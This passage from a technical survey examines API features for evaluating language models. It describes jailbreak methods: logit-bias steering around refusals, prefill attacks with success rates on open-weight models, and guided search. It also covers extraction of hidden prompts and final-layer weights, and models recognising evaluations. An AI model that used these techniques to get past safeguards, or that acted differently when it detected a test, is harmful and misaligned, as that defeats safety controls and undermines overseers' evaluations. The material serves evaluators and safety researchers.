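In practice, the attack needs far more probabilities than a list of 20 tokens provides, so the attacker must use a second feature, usually logit bias, to get the rest, as in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. It also requires an attacker who can see probabilities but doesn't know the whole prompt. A developer with an ordinary API account wrote the system prompt and has nothing to recover, while the end user of a finished product seldom sees any probabilities. The danger is greatest when a company adds secret instructions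 to a model and resells access with log probabilities included.

Switching off log probabilities would not keep prompts secret. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that uses only the reply's text recovered 21% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts, almost as many as the best earlier method that uses probabilities. *PTP* (2026) also uses only text. It trains a model to predict tokens in reverse order, from the reply back to the prompt.

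### Inferring numerical precision

The second leak concerns how a provider runs its model. Computers can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits make a model cheaper to run but round its numbers more coarsely. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that a single API call can reveal which format a model's logits used.

Suppose, for example, that a model can store logits only in steps of 0.25, and the logits for its three tokens are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The softmax subtracts the same constant from each, here about 2.778, to give log probabilities of −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 2.778 to all three makes them multiples again.

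The caller doesn't know the constant, so a program tries each format and searches for a constant that turns all 20 log probabilities into values the format can store. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, and the first logit must be one of them, so there are at most 65,536 constants to try. A wrong constant might fit one or two log probabilities by luck but is very unlikely to fit all 20.

The researchers found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and 16-bit BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Other parts of these models may use different formats. Knowing the format is of little use to an attacker but can help an auditor, because a provider that switches to a coarser format after an evaluation is no longer running quite the same model.

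### Detecting changes after the evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to build a general test for such changes. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities listed with it. It does this ten times on each of two dates, then averages each token's log probabilities for each date. The test statistic is the average gap, across tokens, between the two dates' averages. To see whether the gap could be noise, the program shuffles the 20 readings into two random groups many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the original.

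To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each detection method on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of changed and unchanged models).

| Method | Score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
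| Comparison of sampled replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The researchers checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine changes across 14 endpoints at one provider.

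An alarm is an almost free way for an evaluator to know when to repeat a test, but the evaluator can't tell from it what changed. The cause may be new software, new hardware, a different system prompt or a different model, and only some of these affect safety.

### How AISI used token probabilities to make tests realistic

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to deal with this when testing Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. Among other things, AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent. It used new methods to make the test environment more realistic. According to its summary in Anthropic's system card, these methods "rely on non-public API access" to the probabilities of certain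 output tokens.

The card credits joint research that was then unpublished, probably *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, which researchers from AISI, Anthropic and elsewhere published three months later. In the paper's audits, an auditor model plays the users and tools around the target model. Before the auditor makes each move, a copy of the target reads the conversation with the proposed move and answers with one letter, A for an audit or D for real deployment. The researchers use the log probabilities of both letters to calculate the probability the copy assigns to deployment. The copy then explains what looked artificial, and the auditor revises the move. After several rounds, the audit continues with the version that received the highest deployment probability.

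The log probabilities help here for the same reason they help an attacker. Even when the copy answers A to every version of a move, the log probabilities show that a version with a 10% probability of D is better than one with 2%.

With 11 rounds per move, the targets mentioned being tested far less often. The researchers also showed each target an audit next to a real conversation and asked which looked more real:

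| Target | Audit judged more real: before | After | Score for mentioning a test: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 19% | under 1% |

The method doesn't depend on log probabilities. In a comparison on Sonnet 4.6, the audit looked more real in 12% of pairs at the start and in 29% after four rounds with log probabilities. Asking the copy to choose between two versions gave 30%, and asking it to write down a probability gave 37%. With only 50 audit instructions, the differences between the three methods are too small to rank them confidently. The version with log probabilities was cheaper per round, but the researchers used pairwise choice for their main experiments because it works on models whose log probabilities aren't available, such as GPT-5.5.

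In AISI's main evaluation, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, which AISI attributes mostly to the new methods. But when AISI showed it real conversations beside imitations and asked which was which, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.7. The new methods hardly changed its accuracy. AISI lists this as a limit on its findings, since a model that can tell the difference when asked might also notice it without saying so.

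### Calibration, memorized text and rare behavior

Sneiderman lists calibration among the common uses of log probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives its chosen letter 80% on each of 200 multiple-choice questions, about 160 of those answers should be correct, and only 120 correct answers would show overconfidence. A list of 20 tokens is enough for this check when it includes all the answer letters. Longer answers are harder to check because the probability is split across many wordings of the same answer.

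Log probabilities can also replace repeated sampling. The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this to calculate, from one query, how likely a model is to reproduce a text from its training data. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. An auditor who samples once will probably miss the passage, but someone who samples 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. This method requires log probabilities for text the auditor chooses, but many services return them only for the model's reply.

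In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to harmful behavior. A test with 1,000 queries can miss a failure that appears once a product has handled millions. The researchers therefore estimated each query's chance of bringing out the behavior, even if the reply they saw was a refusal. They found that the highest of these chances rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows.

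Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 has a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%. The researchers fitted a curve of this kind to the ten highest chances in their test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

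In most of their experiments, the researchers used log probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to give a harmful reply. They chose one sentence that gave away dangerous information about a chemical or biological substance and computed the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In other experiments they computed only the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. This matches an attacker who can prefill the reply up to that point. Both measures miss other wordings of the same information, so in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total, and counted those that contained the key word.

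In misuse forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted chance for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Using the sampled replies, the method correctly predicted when the highest chance would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

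All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who runs a guided search breaks that assumption, because each prompt builds on the last. The method can estimate how often many ordinary or unskilled users will encounter a failure, but it doesn't show the most a determined attacker could achieve. Outsiders would also find the method hard to repeat on Claude, since most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the public API doesn't return log probabilities.

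### What to assume when the feature is on, off or restricted

If the deployed interface returns log probabilities, the evaluator must assume that attackers will use them to guide a search. A fair test therefore includes such a search, with thousands of queries per request and a template written for the model. Attackers can guide a search even if the service returns only the chosen token's log probability. In the toy case, the log probability of the refusal's first word fell from −0.0001 to −0.0101 as the compliant word became more likely. This signal is weaker because the probability could be moving to another refusal, but getting it takes one query instead of many thousands.

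If log probabilities are off, an attacker can't run the search directly on that model. Prompts found on another model still worked on four of the six Claude models in 2024, so the evaluator should also test transferred prompts. The evaluator should send requests to check that log probabilities are off and record the date, because OpenAI's developers got different answers from neighboring models and at different times.

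If only selected customers or evaluators can see log probabilities, the evaluation needs a separate threat model for those customers. Other users may still be able to use an attack that evaluators find with log probabilities, because finding the prompt requires them but sending it as plain text does not.

Evaluators should also be ready to lose such access. Anthropic later kept Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing in the UK, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A team whose method depends on log probabilities would benefit from also running a text-only version while it can still run both, so that it can compare later results with earlier ones.

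## Logit bias: steering tokens and recovering hidden numbers

A logit bias adds a number b to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and describes the two extremes as a ban on the token and an exclusive selection of it. At temperature 1, adding b multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, so a token with probability p ends up with probability

p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

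A bias of 5 lifts a token from 1% to 60%, and a bias of −5 cuts a token from 90% to about 6%.

Developers use logit bias to adjust wording and classify inputs. In OpenAI's help page examples, banning "pot" from a sentence about soup may produce "saucepan", and a bias of 5 makes "microwave" more likely. A developer who wants one of two labels can add 100 to the logits of both. This restricts the output to those labels without changing their relative odds, because both logits rise by the same amount.

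Bans are less reliable. The word "time" with a space before it is a different token from "time" without one, and a banned word can still appear with a capital letter or as several smaller tokens. Banning a fragment of a word also affects every other word that contains the fragment.

### Steering around a refusal

A caller can use logit bias to make the usual first words of a refusal less likely or a compliant first word more likely. Suppose a model opens its reply with one refusing word 97% of the time, another refusing word 2.9% of the time and a compliant word 0.1% of the time. If the caller bans the first word, the other two share all the probability in the same proportion as before. Most of it goes to the second refusing word, which rises to about 97%, while the compliant word rises to about 3%.

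Forcing a word works better than banning one. A bias of 100 on the compliant word makes every reply start with it, but the model may still refuse afterward. Forcing several tokens in a row is the imperfect substitute for prefilling described earlier. A classifier that reads the finished reply can still block it.

Auditors can use gentler steering to find behavior that rarely appears. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) includes a method that asks the model for words associated with a behavior, such as deception, and records the log probability of every token as the start of its answer. The method multiplies these log probabilities by a strength λ and adds them to the model's logits at every step of the audit. The researchers used strengths from 0.25 to 1.25 on two small open models. At a strength of 0.5, if the model rated one token 100 times as likely as another, the bias multiplies the odds between them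 by 10. The audit shows that the model can be pushed into a behavior, but it doesn't measure how often the behavior would occur without the push. The method also needs a bias on every token in the vocabulary, which few hosted services would allow.

### Reading hidden logits through a short list

Logit bias lets a user learn far more from a short list of log probabilities. For example, a model might have four tokens with logits 3, 2, 0 and −1, behind an API that returns log probabilities for only the top two.

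| Request | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Token 1, −0.362 | Token 2, −1.362 |
| Add 5 to token 4 | Token 4, −0.420 | Token 1, −1.420 |

The bias lifts token 4 from the bottom to the top of the list, where it leads token 1 by 1. Subtracting the 5 gives −4, so without the bias token 4 is 4 below token 1. The true logits confirm this, since −1 − 3 = −4. The softmax subtracts a different constant in each request, but the constant cancels when the caller compares two tokens in the same reply. In general, if R is a reference token with no bias, then

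zᵢ − z_R = log p′ᵢ − log p′_R − b

where p′ᵢ and p′_R are the probabilities after the bias. Repeating this for every token gives the entire set of logits, except for the one constant that the softmax always hides.

OpenAI's API used to list five tokens. The reference token took one of the five places, so each request revealed four logits, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens required 25,000 requests for each prompt. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also describes a version that recovers five logits per request. In practice, that version needed more requests and gave less precise results because its arithmetic was so sensitive to rounding.

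Tighter limits on the API slow the attack but don't stop it. Suppose the API shows only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. Applying that bias to another token cuts that token's softmax weight by 63%, and the top token's log probability rises slightly because the probabilities must sum to 1. If the other token had a probability of 1%, the rise is about 0.006, and the caller can calculate the token's probability from the rise. If the API shows no log probabilities, the caller can search for the bias at which a token just overtakes the top one. That bias equals the gap between their logits. The paper's best method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API listed five log probabilities.

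### From logits to the model's last layer

As explained earlier, the logit of token i is wᵢ · h. For the whole vocabulary at once, this becomes

z = Wh

where the rows of W are the vectors wᵢ, and h, the hidden state, has d entries, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens. However many prompts the attacker sends, every set of logits is a mixture of the same d columns of W.

For a tiny case, take four tokens and d = 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). The attacker sees neither W nor the hidden states, only the logits:

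| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Token 4 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first, and any further column would also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is therefore 2, so the attacker concludes that d = 2. The rank cannot exceed d, and it reaches d once the prompts are varied enough.

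Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into separate directions and gives the size of each, called its singular value. For the table above, the singular values are about 10.4, 3.5 and 0. Rounding errors would turn the zero into a very small number, so the attacker would look for the sharpest drop and count the values before it.

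The same logits reveal most of W. The first two columns of the table equal W multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix that contains the first two hidden states, so the attacker knows WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. The attacker can't determine G from the logits alone, because a model with weights WG and hidden states G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. In practice, the attacker also knows each logit only relative to a reference token, so a row of weights common to all tokens stays unknown too.

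### The attack on OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* first tests the method on six open models. The method found the hidden size to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, but the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

They then attacked five of OpenAI's hosted models, with the company's permission.

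| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the size costs less because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for recovering that model's final layer applies to the Instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

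The researchers extracted the full layer only from Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in total. After they aligned the result with the true weights to account for the unknown matrix G, the root-mean-square error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. By comparison, randomly initialized weights had an error of about 0.02 in their tests on open models. They did not extract the layers of the other three models, to protect OpenAI's weights, and later deleted the attack data.

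According to the blog post that accompanies *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the idea dates to 2020, but the researchers saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December and gave them the customary 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it did not need to change its API.

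### What OpenAI changed, and what researchers lost

OpenAI kept both features but stopped the bias from changing the returned log probabilities. A developer described the change in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, noting that the bias still affected which tokens the model produced. In the four-token example, a caller who adds 5 to token 4's logit would now usually get token 4 as the reply, but the list would still show tokens 1 and 2 at −0.362 and −1.362, so token 4's logit would stay hidden. A second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reports the same change and adds that the list had grown from 5 tokens to 20. Before the change, a 20-token list would have sped up the attack by revealing 19 logits per request.

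The paper also considered other remedies. A provider could replace the numerical bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack and keep one common use of the feature. It could add noise to the logits, though this would make them somewhat less useful to honest customers. It could also limit the number of biased requests for each prompt, but it would have to track all users' requests together because an attacker can open several accounts.

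The change also affected people who were not attacking anything. The developer who started the first thread had been using a large bias to keep chosen tokens on the list and read their log probabilities. A similar restriction limited *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). Its main audit measures how far a model's score for an action depends on parts of the context that shouldn't count, which requires scores for tokens the auditor chooses. Closed APIs didn't supply those scores, so the researchers instead asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o whether an action was supported and compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". With their two most reliable prompts, GPT-4o mini's answers shifted more on the cases with more improper influence (3.69 against 2.98), but GPT-4o's did not (1.41 against 1.45). Because this method is weaker, it is unclear whether GPT-4o lacks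 the effect or the yes-or-no question fails to detect it. Biased log probabilities would have let the researchers score the chosen tokens directly, one at a time.

Log probabilities, which used to be combined with logit bias, are mostly unavailable on the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, callers must drop log probabilities from their requests unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models deliberately no longer return them. Some services no longer support logit bias either. In 2025 Microsoft listed it as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its Azure cloud service.

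### The leak as a signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta worked out much the same mathematics at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), but drew a different lesson. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's hidden size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty readings can only make the size look larger. OpenAI had asked the other team to keep this number private. The guess may be wrong, since it assumes that OpenAI followed the convention and that about 500 readings were faulty.

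The API also gave them different answers to the same request. They assumed that several slightly different copies of the model were serving requests. They left two tokens unbiased in every request so that they could use the gap between those tokens' logits to identify the copy behind each response, then sorted the readings by copy.

The researchers mainly wanted to hold providers to account. In the four-token model above, token 3's logit is the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and token 4's is their difference. These relations come from W, so they hold for every prompt. Logits of 1, 1, 5 and 0 can't have come from this model. A large model has thousands of such relations, and together they identify it. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs that satisfies them the model's image. They tested this on successive training checkpoints of a small open model, and an output from one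 checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint's image.

An auditor who has recorded a hosted model's image can therefore learn something about what has changed when its outputs change:

| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Slightly different, in a low-rank way | LoRA fine-tuning |
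| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

The third row is a proposal, because the researchers left finding an efficient test to later work. An evaluator would still learn more from the other rows than from the one-token monitor of Chauvin and colleagues, which can't be used to explain the changes it detects. But the monitor costs almost nothing, while Finlayson and colleagues estimate that one image of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo costs $410 to $2,724, depending on how consistent the API's answers are. An auditor might run the monitor continuously and pay for an image only after an alarm, if the API still allowed it.

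Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should regard the leak as a feature. Customers could use it to check that a provider hadn't quietly replaced a model, or that a company wasn't selling somebody else's open model against its license. In their view, knowing the hidden size wouldn't let a competitor fully recover the last layer or improve its own model, and full probabilities only make known attacks cheaper. The claim about the last layer is hard to reconcile with the Ada and Babbage results, which recovered that layer up to an unknown matrix. A provider may also have reasons unrelated to safety for hiding a model's size. But the March 2024 change did have a drawback, because it made an independent check on providers much more expensive.

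### What logit bias reveals by itself

When an API withholds log probabilities, the caller sees only the chosen token. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how much a caller can still learn from it. One of them, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026), uses the chosen token to audit calibration.

The auditor phrases each question so that the answer is A or B, and takes the token with the higher logit as the model's answer. To test whether the model's probability for A is at least t, the auditor adds −ln(t / (1 − t)) to A's logit. For t = 0.8 this bias is −1.39, and if the model still answers A, its original probability for A was at least 80%.

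A single yes or no says little about one question, but the auditor wants an average over many. Take the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, and suppose that A is correct and the model gives it a hidden probability s. The auditor draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, records a penalty of 2(1 − t) if the model falls short of it, and records 0 otherwise. The average penalty over all thresholds is

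∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²

which is exactly the Brier score for that question. When B is correct, a similar penalty averages to s². So one request per question gives an unbiased estimate for the whole test, although the auditor never learns any single probability. The price is extra noise. It adds at most 1/3 to the variance per question, which for a test of 1,000 questions means a standard error of at most about 0.018 from this source.

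Calibration error is harder to estimate than the Brier score. The auditor has to sort the probabilities into ranges and compare confidence with accuracy in each. The estimate also improves more slowly with added questions than it would if the probabilities were visible. Plaud and colleagues tested their method on four open models made to behave like a closed API. With one request per question, it was about as accurate as the search from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which recovers each probability but took four or five requests per question. They also used their method to find the temperature that best corrects a model's over- or underconfidence, and got more than 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities gives. The method handles only questions with two possible answers. It also needs a service that accepts logit bias, so it wouldn't work on the reasoning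 models in Microsoft's list.

In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recover the constant that the softmax removes, which earlier attacks could not recover. In exact arithmetic, a model with logits 30 and 28 behaves just like one with logits 29.875 and 27.875. But in the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighboring values doubles at 32. Chen and Gong add 2 to the first logit and slightly more than 4 to the second, which should put the second token just ahead. In the first model, the sums land at 32, where the wider gap makes them round to the same value. In the second model, they land just below 32, and the second token stays ahead. If the software breaks ties in favor of the first token, the two models give different replies, although their probabilities are identical.

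A series of such comparisons determines a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 requests if the attacker knows roughly where they lie. Without a good guess, the search takes longer. On a small Qwen model running under three common kinds of server software, it averaged about 119 requests and succeeded on every input. Chen and Gong also used only the tokens a tiny model chose to recover its complete final layer, up to the unknown matrix G, including the common row of weights that the 2024 method misses.

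The researchers owned all of these servers. A commercial service would be harder to attack, because the method needs logits that stay exactly the same from one request to the next. In Chen and Gong's tests, changing the number of requests processed together altered 15 of 16 recovered pairs. As a remedy, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In their controlled experiments, this removed every difference they could observe between models that differed only by the constant, and the biases worked as before.

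### Confidentiality and misuse

The 2024 extraction exposed the model's width and one layer. The earlier layers, which produce the hidden state and do nearly all of the computation, stayed secret. The researchers doubt that the attack can reach them, because each one includes a nonlinear step that breaks the rank argument. The width could still help a rival company estimate the total number of parameters. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 7 billion active parameters, based on its supposed width of 4,096.

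Recovering a model's final layer doesn't make the model more willing to answer a harmful request. The layer can't generate text without the rest of the model, and an attacker can obtain it without getting past a refusal. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* finds "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, though it suggests that the weights might improve other attacks. A leaked final layer is therefore little reason to change the verdict of an evaluation of misuse safeguards.

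Access to the full logits is different because it helps attackers recover hidden prompts and guide searches for jailbreaks, two attacks described in the previous section. Recovering a prompt also breaches confidentiality, but the victim may be a developer rather than the provider. The jailbreak search is more directly relevant to misuse. Before March 2024, an attacker could use logit bias to bring the compliant first word onto the list of returned tokens, however unlikely that word was.

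Logit bias alone can still supply that signal, but it takes more requests. In the earlier example, a compliant word with a probability of 0.01% needed a bias of about 9.2 to overtake the refusal's first word, and about 6.9 after a better prompt made the word ten times as likely. An attacker who starts with a range of 0 to 20 and halves it with each request can find the required bias to within 0.1 in eight requests. Hiding log probabilities while keeping logit bias therefore only slows guided search, and an evaluator testing such a service should include a search that uses the required bias as feedback.

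## Prefilling: writing the model's words for it

Prefilling lets a caller write the whole opening of a model's reply in a single request, whereas forcing that opening with logit bias takes one call per token. The model continues from the prefilled text because it computes each new token from all the tokens before it, and nothing in the sequence marks which of them the caller supplied.

### Three forms, and who can use them

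In partial-turn prefill, the caller starts a message in the model's name and the model completes it. In full-turn prefill, the caller writes whole messages in the model's name, and the model then writes a new one. The caller can also prefill hidden reasoning by writing some or all of the reasoning that comes before the answer.

| Form | Hosted models | Self-hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-turn prefill | Closed to most callers on newer Claude models, open on some other services | Available |
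| Full-turn prefill | Open to API callers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Available |
| Prefilled hidden reasoning | Closed where the provider encrypts the reasoning | Available |

People who run a downloaded model on their own computers control the entire token sequence, including the markers that separate roles and those that begin and end the reasoning, so nobody can stop them from using any of the three forms of prefilling.

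On hosted models, access depends on the provider and sometimes on the model. According to Anthropic, partial-turn prefill is "not generally available to external users" on Claude Opus 4.6 and every later model, though chosen evaluators may still get it. Any developer who sends the conversation with each request can edit its history, as described earlier, and can therefore use full-turn prefill. End users of a chat website usually can't use any of the three.

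### Why a few tokens can undo a refusal

A harmful reply usually needs a compliant opening and then harmful text. Let q be the chance that the model opens compliantly, and r the chance that it goes on to produce harmful content once it has. If the model never produces harmful content after opening with a refusal, then

P(harmful reply) = q × r

Suppose q is 0.001 and r is 0.6. An attacker who can send only ordinary messages succeeds on 0.06% of tries, which gives about a 45% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries. With partial-turn prefill, the attacker sets q to 1 and succeeds on 60% of tries. Safety training that lowered q but left r unchanged would not protect against this attacker.

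In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training had done roughly this, and they call the result shallow safety alignment. They credit several earlier papers with noticing similar patterns. Most of their tests used 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of these requests. The researchers then added a short refusal phrase to the start of replies from the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

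To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the safety-trained and base models token by token. They fed both models the same harmful answers and measured how far apart their next-token probabilities were at each position. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ)

where pᵢ is the trained model's probability for token i and sᵢ is the base model's. If the trained model gives a refusing word 99% and a compliant word 1%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the two models later give a pair of words 30% and 70%, and 25% and 75%, it is about 0.006. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

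Qi and colleagues attribute this to the examples used in training. The example answers that people write for training don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on replies it generates itself. Once the model learns to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what would follow one.

The researchers then ran the attack by prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer. They also tested a remedy by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the training samples, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The others began with the refusal as usual.

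| Tokens prefilled | Attack success rate before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without prefilling, the rate was close to zero. Prefilling five tokens was enough to produce most of the effect, as the shallow account predicts. The extra training also weakened attacks that don't use prefilling. The success rate of a suffix search fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of repeated sampling under varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Those attacks are designed to raise q, which helps less when r is low. The training made the model only slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%.

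These measurements come from small models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim. Attacks on recent models are better evidence of whether the weakness has lasted.

### How recent open-weight models hold up

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine ran the largest such test in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026). They tried 23 prefilling strategies on 50 models from six providers, including the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families. For each harmful request, a public copy of Gemma 3 wrote five versions of the prefill for 20 of the strategies, and simple programs transformed existing prefills for the other three. This gave 115 tries per request. The attack needed little skill, because somebody had already removed the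 refusals from that copy of Gemma 3.

The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two judge models assessed each reply without seeing the prefill. An attempt counted as a success only if one judge scored the reply's helpfulness at 0.8 or higher out of 1 and the other classified it as harmful.

The paper's success rates of 95% and above count a request as answered if any of the 115 tries worked. By that count, nearly all the models came close to 100%. The researchers also report success rates for the best single strategy, with five tries per request. Among the six models they examined most closely, the rate was over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct, and 74% for GLM-4.7. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted much better, with a rate of about 32%.

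Some of that success comes from repetition. When the researchers sent DeepSeek-R1 each request 115 times without a prefill, it gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so prefilling can have added at most 17 percentage points. Prefilling added far more on Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which refused most reliably without it.

The success rate depended heavily on the type of prefill. Averaged over the six models, a general expression of willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and one that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. Invented scholarly citations succeeded on 67.5%, and imitations of an internal system message, the most effective type, succeeded on 73.7%. An evaluator who tries only a general expression of willingness will therefore badly underestimate the risk.

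Within most model families, large and small models were about equally vulnerable. The exception was Qwen3-2507 Thinking, whose larger versions were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't protect a model. However, their comparison counts an attack as successful if any of 115 tries works, and most models score near 100% on that measure, so it can't show whether some are harder to attack than others. Success rates for the best single strategy would be a better test of whether size matters.

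Anyone who has a model's weights could instead edit them to remove its refusals, which is called abliteration. Edited copies of Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 78.2% of the requests, those of Qwen3-Next Instruct 91.6% and those of GPT-OSS-120B 98.3%, roughly the same as prefilling with all its strategies. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 compare the best reply from each method. It picked the prefilled replies in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited models' replies in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen models. This comparison probably favors prefilling, whose best reply was chosen from up to 115 per request, compared with five for the edited models.

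The requests mostly called for general knowledge rather than specialist reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The success rates show that these models' refusals fail under prefilling, but they don't measure how much real help an attacker would get.

### Writing the model's reasoning

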